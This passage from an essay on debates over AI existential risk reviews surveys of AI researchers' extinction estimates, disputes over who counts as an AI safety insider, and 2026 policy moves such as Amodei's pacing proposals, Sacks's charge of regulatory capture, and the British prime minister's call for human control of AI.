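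Definitions also help determine what counts as part of the field. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of where research on race falls in relation to AI safety, adopts the definition of AI safety now dominant in the leading developers' safety policies, which covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman attributed fears about loss of control to lay people. Loss of control is now part of the definition, while researchers who study racial harm have to ask whether their work counts as AI safety.

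It is not always clear whether a remark is boundary-work. When the interviewer mentioned critics who think AI progress is stalling, Yudkowsky answered that he had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". Newport, one of those critics, took this to mean that only the original believers could take part. The safety researcher in Newport's comments took it as an argument about content, that newcomers wrongly assume language models are the only kind of AI. Yudkowsky could have meant both.

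People who sell AI draw boundaries too. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026) draws on interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors in New York. The interviewees contrasted their own sober work with that of the "hype-beasts" in San Francisco, while using and profiting from the same visions of what AI would do. Advocates of nanotechnology had treated Drexler similarly. The interviews covered only one city, and people in San Francisco may well draw the same contrast between themselves and others.

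### What surveys of AI researchers found

The largest survey on extinction itself, run by AI Impacts in 2023, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The 1,321 people who estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

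Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that every participant who finished had answered two questions about catastrophic outcomes, drawn from a set of four versions. The median answer was 5 percent for three of the versions and 10 percent for the fourth.

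Grace's reply shows that the result did not depend on the wording of one phrase. It does not account for people who, like Dietterich, saw the questions and left. About 20,000 researchers were invited, and roughly one in seven took part. If half of the participants put the risk at 5 percent or more, they number about 1,390, or 7 percent of those invited. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent, depending on the views of those who did not take part. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone is not enough to determine the actual share.

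The answers clearly depend on who is asked. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a question adapted from the one quoted above. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in more than 90 countries without asking about extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the open question they used: "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3 percent gave an answer about existential risk. This fits the earlier survey quite well and doesn't prove that experts are calm, since a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction and is certain that AI is already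 spreading disinformation may sensibly name disinformation.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a smaller survey, of 111 AI experts. While 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that agents with different goals would seek the same means. The author concluded that many experts know little about the main ideas of AI safety. This matters because critics can't have refuted arguments they haven't encountered. But the finding can also be used to dismiss anyone who disagrees. People who find a subject unconvincing seldom learn its vocabulary, so skepticism may cause the ignorance as well as result from it.

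These surveys give very little support to the objection that only outsiders worry, and none to the opposite claim that the profession regards extinction as its most pressing problem.

### Fiction and self-interest in 2026

By 2026 the subject had moved well into politics. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already repeated the 2023 warning to the European Parliament. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

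In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. Good had described that process in 1965.

In November, Dario Amodei proposed legislation for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has turned to its own advantage.

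Sacks's charge is worth considering because some of Amodei's proposals would benefit a large company. Anthropic can afford assessors and testers more easily than a new competitor can, and a waiting period that binds everyone would help the leading companies keep their lead. Other proposals would hurt Anthropic. A government with the power to block training could block Anthropic's, and Amodei announced in the same essay that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. An adviser could test the charge by checking which companies each rule would burden. This would help in deciding whether the law is a good one, but not in judging how dangerous the machines are, since a company can profit from a rule against a real danger.

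O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence helps the companies escape regulation, while Sacks thinks they want regulation because they would gain from it. Both could be partly right, since a company might seek weak rules for itself and strict ones for its rivals. But a motive that can explain demands for both more rules and fewer explains too much, which was Popper's complaint about Adler's psychology.

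On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, he warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Burnham has no AI company to protect, so he is harder to accuse of self-interest, and companies were openly pursuing the automated research he described.

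Critics now accuse people who warn about AI of self-interest as well as of science fiction. Farrell and Shalizi published their essay in the same year as Sacks's remark, and O'Sullivan had made both charges together. The charge of self-interest became possible when powerful people gave the warning. Nobody could have accused the Singularity Institute of regulatory capture in 2005, when it had no product and no regulator. The charge of science fiction, in turn, is hard to make against the head of a company that spends billions of dollars on AI.
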